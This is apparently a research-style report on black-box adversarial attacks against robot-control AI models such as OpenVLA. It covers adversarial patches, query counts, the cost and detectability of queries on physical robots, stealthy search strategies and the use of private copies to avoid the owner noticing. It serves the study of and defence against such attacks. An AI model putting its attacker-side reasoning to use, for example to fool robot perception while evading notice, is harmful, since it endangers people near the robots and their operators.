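# How the cost and visibility of queries change attacks on AI-controlled robots

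## Robots run by learned models, and what a black-box attack is

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world, for example by controlling a robot arm, a legged robot or a self-driving car. In many of these machines, a neural network now turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movement. A small, well-chosen change to a neural network's input can make its output badly wrong. An attacker who can't look inside the network usually finds such a change by trying many inputs and observing the outputs. This is easy to do against a website that labels photographs, but with a robot, each try may mean waiting for an arm to move in view of anyone in the room.

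### From an instruction to a movement

A robot arm told to put the bread in the basket may run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA model as a system that takes images and natural-language instructions and directly generates control commands.

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a much-studied robot-control model of the same name, which has seven billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. Its developers trained it on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. At each step, the model takes the instruction and one camera image, 224 pixels square. Two vision encoders turn the image into lists of numbers, and a small network converts them into a form that a language model, Llama 2, accepts. Llama 2 then produces tokens as it would for text, but these tokens stand for movement. *SCALE* (2026)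 describes the seven tokens produced at each step: three move the gripper through space, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Each token picks one of 256 bins, which divide the usual range of movement in the training data into equal slices. Software turns the bins back into continuous commands, which it typically rescales to suit the particular robot, as *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes. The arm moves a little, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

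OpenVLA never writes out a plan. If the bread reaches the basket, it is because each of many small movements came out about right. Some newer models output a batch of movements at once. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which a model called SmolVLA generated 50 actions at a time, and the robot performed the first ten before the model took in a new image.

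In earlier systems, a language model acted as a planner and chose from a list of ready-made skills, such as "pick up" or "place", which separate controllers carried out. Kawaharazuka and colleagues exclude such planners from their definition of a VLA model. An attacker who tampers with a planner's input can make it choose the wrong skill, but the robot can still only do what is on the list. A VLA model has no such list, and a slight change to the image can shift every movement a little.

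Self-driving cars have traditionally used a third arrangement, with separate modules for perception, planning and control. *MANGO* (2026) contrasts VLA models with autonomous systems built this way. The perception module labels what the cameras pick up (a stop sign, a pedestrian), and other software decides how the car responds. An attack on the perception module is much like an attack on an ordinary image classifier, but a misread sign does harm only if the later modules act on the mistake.

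### Adversarial examples and levels of access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model err. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixels. In the usual mathematical version, the attacker starts from an image x and looks for an image x′ that the model gets wrong, with each pixel differing from the original by at most a small amount ε.

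That version assumes control over every pixel, which few people have over a robot's camera. An adversarial patch, a printed or displayed image that can look like anything, needs to cover only part of the camera's view. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, put small colourful patches in view of VLA-controlled robots and cut success on simulated tasks by up to 100%. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested a printed patch against a real Franka arm whose task was to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, carried on when the experimenters took it away, and stopped again when they put it back.

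How hard it is to design such a patch depends on what the attacker can find out about the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and use them to compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in any pixel. A black-box attacker can't read the weights, but the term covers very different situations. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them partly by whether the attacker can query the target and partly by how much each answer reveals.

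The most generous black-box setting gives the attacker the model's scores, meaning its confidence in each possible label. With scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a random pattern u to the image, subtract the same pattern from it, and compare the two scores P for the label they want. Averaging over n patterns gives

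g ≈ (1 / 2σn) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where σ sets the strength of the patterns. Each estimate takes 2n queries, and the attack needs many estimates. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) also describes a cruder approach, random search: change the image at random, and keep the change if the correct label's score falls.

A decision-based attacker sees only the final label. Brendel and colleagues' method starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping a step only if the model still gets the label wrong. Attackers generally need more queries when they get less feedback. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 with full scores to 2.7 million with labels alone.

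In the most restrictive case, the attacker has no access to the target. Suya and colleagues give the example of an attacker who writes malware to get past a victim's detector but cannot query it. The only option left is a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the input on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hopes it also works on the target.

Robots fit this scheme awkwardly, because their output is a movement, which is neither a score nor a label. In Han and colleagues' black-box attack, the attacker submits images and instructions and receives the predicted action as numbers. These are much more informative than a label, because the attacker can measure how far each attempt was from the movement they wanted. In *AdvNav* (2026), which attacks navigation agents, the attacker receives the probability of every valid action along with the final navigation results. Both papers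 call this black-box access, but a person standing next to a robot arm would only see it move.

### Why researchers count queries

The number of queries is a natural measure of the effort needed to attack a classifier behind a web service. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that a provider may answer slowly or charge for each answer. One commercial service charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still counts an attack as successful only if it finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of queries.

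*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers too often assume attackers can send unlimited queries with nobody watching. This is doubtful even on the web, since *Blacklight* (2020) found that efficient attacks sent thousands of nearly identical images, a pattern that stateful detection (a defence that stores and compares past queries) can look for. The number of queries is a fair measure of an attack's difficulty only if queries are easy to make, private, repeatable and answered exactly, and all four assumptions can fail on a robot.

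A physical query requires a real robot to sense and act, so it takes as long as the robot needs to carry it out, and a faster computer won't speed it up much. Once the arm has put the bread in the basket, someone has to take it out before the next attempt. If the robot belongs to someone else, the attacker also can't query it in private, because the owner is likely to notice an arm that keeps freezing over a slice of bread.

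An attempt on a robot is harder to repeat than one on a classifier, which can be given the same picture again. The robot's own actions change the pictures it receives next. Puthumanaillam and colleagues note that a slightly different reach can alter the gripper's position, its contact with objects and what it hides from the camera, so every later decision rests on different images. In simulation they could restart each attempt from an identical scene, but on a real table nobody can put the bread back to within a pixel of where it was.

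A robot's model also doesn't always produce the same output from the same input. Four of the nine VLA models in their simulated tests generate actions partly by random sampling. The researchers removed this variation by fixing the random seed, which an outsider can't do on someone else's robot. Changes in lighting and camera angle add more variation. The gradient estimate above depends on small differences between pairs of scores, which noise can easily hide. Brendel and colleagues remarked that a defender could severely impede such estimates by deliberately adding randomness to a classifier, and some robots already have randomness built in. An attacker can average it out, but this takes more trials.

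The same paper names autonomous cars as a target for decision-based attacks, but it assumes that the attacker can observe the model's decision for arbitrary inputs. An attacker at the roadside can't do that, but one who has the car's perception software on a workbench can, so the old assumptions fit that case fairly well. They may also fit some robots. The OpenVLA release includes a server that computes actions on a remote computer and streams them to the robot, and anyone who can send images to such a server could query the model without moving the robot's arm.

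### Three things that papers call a query

Much confusion comes from the word "query" itself, which papers use for events of very different size.

The smallest query is one model output on a stored image. Han and colleagues collect frames from earlier robot runs, use software to paste candidate patches into them, and read the model's predicted actions. No robot moves during these queries, and an attacker with enough computers can run many of them at once.

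A query can also mean one control step on a moving robot. The computation is the same, but the robot then acts on the output, and the next image depends on what it did. An attacker who wants to test the tenth image of an attempt has to run the robot through the first nine steps.

The largest is a rollout, one complete attempt at a task. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can often reach a deployed VLA model only through rollouts. Its attack edits the instruction, runs the whole task in simulation, and compares the result with a normal attempt. The attacker learns only after the attempt ends whether the robot failed, took longer or broke more constraints.

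Puthumanaillam and colleagues are unusually careful in counting queries. They count the queries in rollouts as R × K × q, where R is the number of repeated rollouts, K is the number of times the model takes in a new image during each rollout, and q is the number of samples it generates each time. With their simulation settings, an attempt of 180 actions would take 180 queries for OpenVLA, 18 for SmolVLA (ten actions per query) and 1,440 for VLA-0, which they run eight times for every action. Physically, all three are one arm making one attempt. Their total for an attack also includes outputs on stored observations, so readers can't work out from the total alone how long a robot would have to move.

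Testing on stored images takes fewer resources than running rollouts, but it also measures something different. When the OpenVLA developers compressed their model to 8-bit precision, it predicted recorded actions about as accurately as before, but its success rate on a real arm fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. They attributed the drop to speed, because the compressed model ran at only 1.2 steps a second on their hardware, while the training data came from a controller running at five steps a second. A test on stored images could not have revealed this problem. For the same reason, a patch that scores well on stored images may do better or worse once the robot starts to move.

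### Attack success and clean failure

Without an attack, the compressed model failed more than 40% of its tasks, and the full-precision version failed nearly 30%. Any figure for an attack's success should therefore appear with the clean failure rate, which is the share of tasks the robot fails without an attack or with a harmless patch in view.

Han and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of rollouts that fail for any reason, and they also report the two clean rates. The table gives their failure rates for OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. DURA is their own black-box attack, and TMA-NES is an older patch attack they adapted to use estimated gradients.

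| Task suite | No patch | Harmless patch | TMA-NES | DURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 27.0% | 43.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | 11.6% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 96.0% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 26.0% | 30.0% | 68.0% |
| Long | 46.3% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 39.5% | 42.3% | 86.0% |

TMA-NES had an attack success rate of 42.3%, but a harmless patch scored 39.5% on the same measure and did more damage than the attack on two of the four suites. DURA clearly has an effect, with a rate of 86.0%. If its patch never rescues a task that would otherwise have failed, it made the robot fail about 77% of the tasks it would have completed with a harmless patch in view: (86.0 − 39.5) / (100 − 39.5). On the Long suite, where the robot often fails even without an attack, the same calculation gives about 39%, although DURA's attack success rate there is 80%.

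Other papers define success differently. Wu and colleagues report the drop in task success compared with normal instructions, which averaged 20.6% across six models. Puthumanaillam and colleagues exclude episodes that the robot fails under the ordinary instruction, and count an attack as successful only if the robot does the different task that the attacker chose. By that stricter test, their attack reached 91.8% on OpenVLA. Because the definitions differ, the three attacks should not be ranked by these numbers.

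Small samples also make results from real machines harder to interpret. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran 15 trials per task condition on their physical arm, so a single dropped object changes the rate for that condition by almost seven percentage points.

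## How many queries attacks make, and what they would cost on a robot

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can use its scores to estimate how to change an image, or search along the boundary between images the model gets right and images it gets wrong. Both methods now take far fewer queries than they did in 2018. But the published counts come from attacks on models running on a computer, where a query takes a fraction of a second and nobody sees it.

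### Estimating a direction from scores

Ilyas and colleagues' estimator compares pairs of opposite variations. Han and colleagues use a close relative of it in the black-box version of DURA, their patch attack on VLA models. At each update, the attacker makes K random variations of the current patch, pastes them into stored camera frames, and measures a loss L for each variation, which is the distance between the action the model predicts and the action the attacker wants. The estimated direction is

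g = (1 / K) × Σ (Lₖ − b) × (√α / √(1 − α)) × εₖ

where εₖ is the random noise in variation k, α sets how strong the noise is, and b is a constant such as the average loss. Variations with an unusually high loss pull g towards their own noise, and the attacker then moves the patch the opposite way. Any single variation is a poor guide, but the errors tend to cancel, and the average approaches the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the loss. Subtracting b doesn't change that average, because the noise itself averages to zero, but it makes the estimate less erratic. A larger K also makes it less erratic, and most of the queries go on this.

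A newer method does more computation between queries to learn more from each one. The attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), called RIBA, trains a small network to predict how a change to the image will affect the target's scores. After every query, RIBA updates this network 40 times and the part that proposes new changes 120 times. Against a standard classifier of 32-pixel images, RIBA needed a median of 50 queries per image, compared with 67 for Square Attack, an established form of random search. On larger photographs, RIBA needed 79 queries against a vision transformer, compared with 102 for Square Attack, but it needed 66 against an older convolutional network, where Square Attack needed only 31.

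These numbers are much smaller than the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues reported, partly because the tasks differed. Their attack had to produce one particular wrong label, while RIBA succeeded with any wrong label. Results also depend on the classifier. Against one hardened by training on adversarial examples, RIBA succeeded on only 18% of 100 images, and a strong white-box attack did no better. RIBA's successes took a median of 414 queries.

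An attack on a robot may need more than 50 queries. RIBA can change every pixel of one stored image, and the change has to work only on that image, whereas a patch covers a small part of the view and has to keep working as the arm, the objects and the lighting change. Krone and colleagues also cut RIBA's average number of rounds from 107 to 24 by testing eight variations at a time, although the total number of images tested rose to about 190. A robot attack would lose this advantage, because a web service can process eight images together but a single robot can't look at eight versions of the same scene at once.

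### Searching along a boundary

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) breaks decision-based attacks into two operations. One measures the distance to the boundary in a given direction, usually by binary search. The attacker takes a correctly labelled image and a misclassified one, tests the image halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. The other uses a single query to check whether a particular image is misclassified. Most attacks choose a direction, measure the distance to the boundary, adjust the direction to shorten that distance, and repeat.

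An attack called OPT measures the distance dᵢ along n slightly altered directions, each with its own random change rᵢ, and compares it with the current distance d:

δ = (1 / n) × Σ (d − dᵢ) × rᵢ

The result δ is the adjustment to the direction. This estimator works like the score-based one but uses distances instead of scores, and each distance takes several queries to measure. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump save queries by checking only whether each random change helps or hurts, so each term in the sum counts as +1 or −1. RayS reverses the change in one rectangular block of pixels and keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer, without estimating a direction.

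Debenedetti and colleagues ran these attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and recorded the median number of queries each attack needed to bring the change to the image below a fixed size. They also counted "flagged" queries, where the model still gave the label the attacker was trying to escape. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two counts.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Total queries | Flagged | Not flagged |
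|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Whole image | 9,731 | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| Boundary Attack | Whole image | 4,555 | 3,843 | 712 |
| Sign-OPT | Whole image | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1,345 |
| HopSkipJump | Whole image | 1,752 | 953 | 799 |
| HopSkipJump | Each pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 | 1,802 |
| RayS | Each pixel | 328 | 244 | 84 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how quickly the field was moving, since Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. The two limits measure different things, so RayS's 328 queries and OPT's 9,731 come from different tests.

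The counts also assume that the attacker can make extremely fine adjustments. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of explicit images, they had to submit ordinary image files, in which the smallest change to a pixel is one part in 255. That was about four times coarser than RayS's usual precision, and the attack produced much larger, noticeable changes. A printed patch seen through a robot's camera would give the attacker even coarser control.

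### DURA's 204,800 queries

Han and colleagues published the DURA attack in August 2026. With its default settings, the black-box version makes 100 updates to a patch and uses 2,048 queries for each, or 204,800 queries per patch. To make one patch work in many scenes, DURA uses frames from several robot runs with different instructions. It keeps the patch looking natural by searching inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator, instead of adjusting pixels directly.

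The number of model outputs may be higher than 204,800. The paper describes the attacker pasting each candidate patch into a whole batch of frames, and the timing tests used batches of 16. If each of the 2,048 queries is a candidate patch tested on 16 frames, making one patch takes 16 × 204,800, or about 3.3 million, outputs.

The robot's failure rate rose steadily with the number of queries used to make the patch, from 49% of rollouts at 128 queries per update (12,800 in total) to 100% at 2,048 per update. Han and colleagues describe the rate as already relatively high at 512 queries per update, or 51,200 in total. With TMA-NES, the older attack they adapted for comparison, the failure rate stayed between about 40% and 48% regardless of the number of queries.

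OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the simulated tasks without a patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so an attack that raises the failure rate to 49% is weak. By the earlier calculation, the patch made with 12,800 queries spoiled about 16% of the tasks the robot would have completed with a harmless patch in view. The result at the other end of the range is also in some doubt, because the main results use the same budget of 2,048 queries per update but average an 86.0% failure rate across four sets of tasks, and only the Spatial set reached 100%. If the budget test used only the Spatial tasks, the right comparison is their 27.0% failure rate with a harmless patch, and the 12,800-query patch spoiled about 30% of the tasks the robot would otherwise have completed.

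DURA did better against π₀-FAST, a VLA model that outputs several actions at a time. The robot failed 100% of rollouts under DURA, compared with 14.5% without a patch and 20.8% with a harmless one. The failure rate was 31.3% under TMA-NES and 26.0% with another team's transfer patch.

Han and colleagues also measured how often the robot performed the action the attacker had chosen, such as staying still, to distinguish control from distraction. With black-box patches on OpenVLA, the robot did so in 67.3% of steps on average, compared with 25.0% without a patch. This is good evidence that the patches gave the attacker control, though it was far from complete.

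Both sets of columns in the paper's main results report simulated tests, although one is headed "Simulated" and the other "Physical". The black-box patches average 86.0% in the "Simulated" columns and 79.3% in the "Physical" columns. For the "Physical" results, Han and colleagues made the patch with a version of OpenVLA trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots, and then tried it on the simulated tasks. This is why the rates for no patch and a harmless patch are identical in both sets.

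DURA demonstrates its attack on a real Franka arm in one task, with one fixed camera, and reports no success rate or number of trials. A printed patch could freeze the arm or make it move forward at the wrong time. This shows that a patch prepared on a computer can affect a real arm, but not how often it will. DURA's queries all use stored images, so the patch was not developed by trial and error on a real arm.

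### Which queries cost the most

A simple count treats every query as equally costly. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems such as content filters. Uploading an innocent photograph to a social network costs almost nothing, but uploading one that the filter flags can get the account suspended. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

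where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the base cost of making one, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of being flagged. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook, for example, allowed 1,000 photographs in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

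They then redesigned the attacks so that fewer queries would be flagged, borrowing from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. Suppose there are 1,000 small steps between a misclassified image and the original. Binary search finds the boundary in about ten queries, and the filter flags roughly half of them. A line search starts at the misclassified end and moves one step at a time towards the original, so the filter flags only the last query, but the search takes up to 1,000 queries. A two-stage search, with large steps and then small ones, takes at most about 63 queries, and the filter flags only two of them.

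The commercial detector flagged 172 of the 225 queries made by ordinary RayS and 79 of the 311 made by the stealthy version. At seven violations per account, an attacker using the stealthy version would need 12 accounts instead of 25. Eykholt and colleagues call such work a promising first step, but point out that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to make defenders suspicious.

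On a robot, the queries most likely to expose an attack are usually the ones that succeed. A patch that works makes a robot arm freeze in front of whoever is using it. If the patch fails, the arm puts the bread in the basket as usual, and there is nothing to notice. With a content filter, the risk comes from failed queries, because someone may notice the attack when the filter flags an image.

A method that reduces flagged queries may therefore reduce the wrong kind for an attack on a robot. In the test on the commercial detector, 53 of ordinary RayS's queries got past the filter, and 232 of the stealthy version's did. If each of these had made a robot visibly malfunction, the stealthy attack would have caused more than four times as many malfunctions. The line search is especially unsuitable, because every query except the last is a working attack.

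Score-based attacks, by contrast, seem stealthier on a robot than on a content filter. Debenedetti and colleagues describe them as blatantly non-stealthy, because they typically start from the original image and a filter would flag their attempts. RIBA stops as soon as it succeeds, so a successful run of 50 queries contains 49 failures. A filter would flag those failures, while a robot's owner would see 49 fairly normal movements and one fault. The attacker would still need a way to read the scores, which a robot arm doesn't display.

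An attacker could reverse the line search, starting from the original image and stopping at the first malfunction. But the reversed search would lose one advantage of the stealthy method. Stealthy RayS often stops a search early without a single flagged query, because each query that gets past the filter already confirms that the attack works with a smaller change. On the victim's robot, an attacker can confirm that a patch works only by making the robot malfunction at least once, which people might notice.

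This reversal has exceptions. Someone may notice the patch, or the person holding it, whatever the arm does. Robots also fail without any attack, so an owner who is used to dropped objects may ignore a few more. Failed attempts to get a forbidden instruction past a robot's safety filter may leave a record, as they do on a website.

### Whether a framework for unequal costs fits robots

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) extended the idea of unequal costs to any cost ratio. In its framework, a query costs c\* if the model still gives the original label and 1 if it doesn't. A content filter has a large c\*, while a robot whose malfunctions attract attention has a c\* below 1. The paper assumes that c\* is at least 1, but notes in passing that the framework is almost the same for smaller values.

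The remark is mostly right in theory. The framework replaces binary search with a search that divides the interval in the ratio 1 to c\*, which makes the higher-cost answer less likely. The attacker tests points close to the misclassified image when c\* is 1,000, and points close to the original, where a robot would probably behave normally, when c\* is 1/1,000. The published routine needs a small correction because it rounds its steps up. When c\* is below 1, it can land on an endpoint whose answer is already known and repeat that query forever.

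The framework also changes how the attacker estimates a direction. HopSkipJump samples images around a point on the boundary, and about half of them fall on each side. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the samples away from the original image, so that fewer queries are expensive, and then give more weight to the expensive answers to correct for the move. Their equations cover only moves in that direction, whereas someone attacking a robot would want to move towards the original. Swapping the expensive and inexpensive queries leaves the optimisation problem the same, except that the cost ratio becomes 1/c\*. The mathematics therefore still applies, as long as the boundary is nearly flat around the point, which the paper already assumes.

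The experimental results don't carry over so easily, because all of them come from attacks on image classifiers with c\* set to 2 or more. The gains were large when the costs were very unequal. With c\* at 1,000 and the largest budget in the main results, the full method roughly halved the size of the change that HopSkipJump needed to fool one vision transformer. Nobody has shown a similar gain with the costs reversed, or on a robot.

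The bigger problem is that the framework assigns a fixed cost to each kind of query and adds these costs together. Some robot malfunctions are more noticeable than others. For example, an arm that stops dead attracts more attention than one that hesitates. Salmani and colleagues leave costs that vary with the model's confidence to future work. Adding up costs also doesn't account for discovery, since the search ends if the owner finds and removes the patch, however much budget the attacker has left.

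### From queries to days of robot time

None of these papers estimates how long DURA's search would take on a real robot. The calculations from here on are this report's own rough estimates, based on the papers' figures.

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) is a good source for the speed of real trials. It describes a system that lets robots test themselves. At each station, a small arm attempts a task, one trained model judges whether it succeeded, and another usually controls the arm while it puts everything back. The system reboots failed motors and messages a person if it gets stuck. Its reported capacity is 500 episodes (complete rollouts) per 24 hours. On one measured day, a station with a drawer ran about 850 episodes, totaling 60,000 control steps, and needed human help three times.

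This is a generous estimate of what an attacker could do, because the researchers owned the arm, controlled the lighting and had trained a model to reset the scene. Zhou and colleagues note that, without such a system, evaluating OpenVLA and the models it competed with took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour. At that pace, 204,800 rollouts would take about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

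The time that DURA's search would take depends mostly on what counts as a query:

| What the attacker learns from | Assumed speed | Time for 204,800 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Each control step | 5 steps per second | 11 hours |
| Each control step | 60,000 steps per day (AutoEval's measured day) | 3.4 days |
| Each new image, with ten actions per image | 5 actions per second | 4.7 days |
| Each rollout | 850 per day (AutoEval's measured day) | 241 days |
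| Each rollout | 500 per day (AutoEval's stated capacity) | 410 days |

To finish the search in 11 hours, the attacker would need a display, such as a tablet in the camera's view, that shows a new candidate patch at every step. The 11-hour figure also excludes the time needed to reset the scene. At AutoEval's measured speed, which includes resets and other delays, the search takes more than three days. Models that perform several actions before taking in a new image would slow the attacker further, because changing the display between images has no effect.

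Whether 11 hours or 410 days is the better estimate depends on how much an onlooker can learn from the robot's motion. DURA needs to know how far each predicted action was from the desired one. OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per step, each with 256 possible values, so an attacker who receives those values can get up to 56 bits of information per step. A person who sees only whether the bread reached the basket gets at most one bit per rollout. Someone filming the arm would get an amount between these, because a video can show which way the gripper moved but would probably miss small differences.

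Even if an attacker could read the motion accurately, a moving robot would be less useful than a set of stored frames. DURA tests each candidate patch on the same frames, so any difference in the loss comes from the patch. On a moving arm, the attacker has to separate the patch's effect from the movement the robot would have made anyway. Motors also take time to respond, so one movement can run into the next. AutoEval's arms finish each movement before the next begins, which would make them easier to read than arms that move continuously.

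Judging patches step by step is also risky. Puthumanaillam and colleagues show that an attack's effect on the final outcome depends on the errors it causes at every step, and that early errors can matter most. A patch that produces the right movement halfway through a task may not work if it is present from the beginning.

The 410-day figure could also be too low. It assumes that a search designed for detailed numerical feedback would work equally well with one result per rollout, but with so much less information the search would probably need more queries. On the other hand, attackers don't have to test every candidate with a full rollout. In their attack on written instructions, Puthumanaillam and colleagues score many candidates on stored observations and run rollouts only for the most promising. This saves a great deal of robot time but requires access to the model itself. They acknowledge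 that assuming query access may overestimate what attackers can do when a robot is fully locked down.

At 500 rollouts a day, DURA's smallest tested budget of 12,800 queries would take about 26 days, but the patch it produced barely beat a harmless one. The 51,200-query version would take 102 days.

### How noise adds to the number of trials

So far, the arithmetic assumes that each trial gives a reliable answer. Suppose instead that one patch makes the robot fail 50% of the time and another 60%. The usual formula for the number of rollouts needed with each patch to tell them apart is

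n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The answer is 384, and a slightly more exact version of the formula gives 388, so the attacker needs roughly 390 rollouts per patch. Comparing the two patches would keep an AutoEval station busy for more than a day and a half.

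Large differences are much easier to detect. About 15 rollouts each would distinguish DURA's 86.0% failure rate from a harmless patch's 39.5%. Noise is therefore a serious obstacle to developing an attack through many small improvements, but a minor one to checking an existing strong attack.

Methods like DURA don't have to settle every comparison before moving on, because they average over thousands of variations. But the published query budgets come from tests on stored frames, which have much less noise to average out.

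Real robots also change over time. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the same model nine times in a row, with 50 trials each. The first seven results stayed within about ten percentage points, which is no more variation than chance would produce with so few trials. After about eight hours the scores fell, and the researchers blamed overheating motors in their arm, which costs less than $3,500. They now pause the tests for 20 minutes every six hours. An attacker who tested one patch in the morning and another in the evening could easily credit the second patch with a drop in scores that overheating had caused.

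### The chance of staying unnoticed

If someone notices each trial with probability q, and the trials are independent, the chance that an attacker remains unnoticed over n trials is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Even a small chance of discovery per trial, q, adds up over many trials. If q is 1%, an attacker has a 61% chance of getting through 50 trials unnoticed, but only a 4% chance of getting through 328, the number of queries RayS needed on ResNet-50. The chance of getting through the 390 rollouts needed to measure one patch in the example above is 2%. For an even chance of completing 204,800 trials unnoticed, q would have to be about 3.4 in a million.

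The same formula shows how much the reversal could matter. Suppose people notice 1% of malfunctions but only 0.1% of trials in which the robot behaves normally. These rates are invented for illustration, but the query counts below come from the attack on the commercial image detector. Ordinary RayS, with 53 malfunctions and 172 normal trials, would have a 49% chance of staying unnoticed. The stealthy version, with 232 malfunctions and 79 normal trials, would have a 9% chance.

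In practice, the trials wouldn't be independent. A person who has seen the arm freeze twice in a morning will probably watch it more closely, while one who sees it fail every day may stop paying attention. The formula also works badly for control steps, because an onlooker would see an 11-hour session with a flickering tablet beside the robot rather than 204,800 separate events. For such a search, the chance of discovery per hour is a better measure.

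These risks apply only to trials that someone else might see. An attacker who can search on a private copy needs the victim's robot for little more than the final attempt.

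## Querying a copy instead of the victim's robot

A private copy is a robot, model or simulator that resembles the victim's and that an attacker can test unobserved. The costs worked out above apply in full only to attackers who can't get a good one. There are five main kinds:

| Copy | What the attacker can observe | Who else can see the tests | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded VLA model | Predicted movements and gradients | Nobody | The victim's fine-tuning, cameras and safety software |
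| Hosted language model that the robot also uses | Written answers | The company that hosts it | The victim's private instructions, list of skills and safety filters |
| Robot of the same type | Complete rollouts | Nobody, unless the robot reports to its maker | The victim's fine-tuning, surroundings and safety settings |
| Physics simulator | Simulated rollouts | Nobody | Exact lighting, textures and friction |
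| Learned video simulator | Generated videos of rollouts | Nobody, if it runs on the attacker's computers | Reliable behaviour when objects touch |

A purchased robot or a simulator supplies only a body and its surroundings. The attacker still needs the victim's model, or one like it, to control the body.

### Downloaded and hosted models

Anyone can download several well-known VLA models. In April, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots that companies may use in production. NVIDIA lists the three-billion-parameter base version under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. The company Physical Intelligence has released π₀ and its successor π₀.₅, which has the same licence according to LeRobot, an open-source robotics library.

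These models run on ordinary hardware. Physical Intelligence recommends a graphics card with more than 8 GB of memory for running its models and more than 22.5 GB for light fine-tuning. One high-end consumer card can do both. A user-made page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *rskill gr00t n17 libero*, reports that GR00T N1.7 takes about 100 milliseconds per step on an 8 GB card. At that speed, DURA's 204,800 queries would take less than six hours, and the higher estimate of 3.3 million outputs would take about four days. Han and colleagues didn't attack this model, so these times are only rough estimates.

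An attacker with the weights may not need so many queries anyway, because they can compute the gradient that DURA has to estimate.

The victim's model may differ from the public one, however. Physical Intelligence expects most users to fine-tune π₀ on data from their own robots. According to LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* page, the public version of π₀.₅ also lacks parts of the original system, including the one that predicts subtasks. Other robots may run exactly the model that anyone can download. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1*, for example, is already fine-tuned to pick up and place an apple with a Unitree G1 humanoid, and its licence allows commercial use.

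A copy of the model may also lack the safety software that runs on the victim's robot. Zhou and colleagues, for example, confine their robot arms to a fixed workspace and limit the force at each joint. An attack that swings an arm off the table when tested on the model alone would do much less on a robot with these limits.

If a robot uses a hosted language model as its planner, an attacker can open an account with the same provider and try out instructions there. The robot's owner does not see these queries, but the provider can log every one. The attacker has to guess the instructions and list of skills that the robot's developer sends with each request. The provider charges for each query, but the bill need not be large. At the 2018 price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted for an image-labelling service, 204,800 queries would cost about $490.

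### A robot of the same type

A private robot can be fairly cheap. The arm in Zhou and colleagues' self-testing stations costs less than $3,500, and the camera is an ordinary webcam. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work, or under five hours including training the models that judge and reset the scene. Humanoids and industrial arms cost more, and self-driving cars cost more still.

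Such a station can also stay consistent. OpenVLA's success rates on three tasks changed by at most six percentage points over two months and about 200 hours of operation. Zhou and colleagues also let outside researchers test models on two of their stations, but these tests aren't private because the system records them on video.

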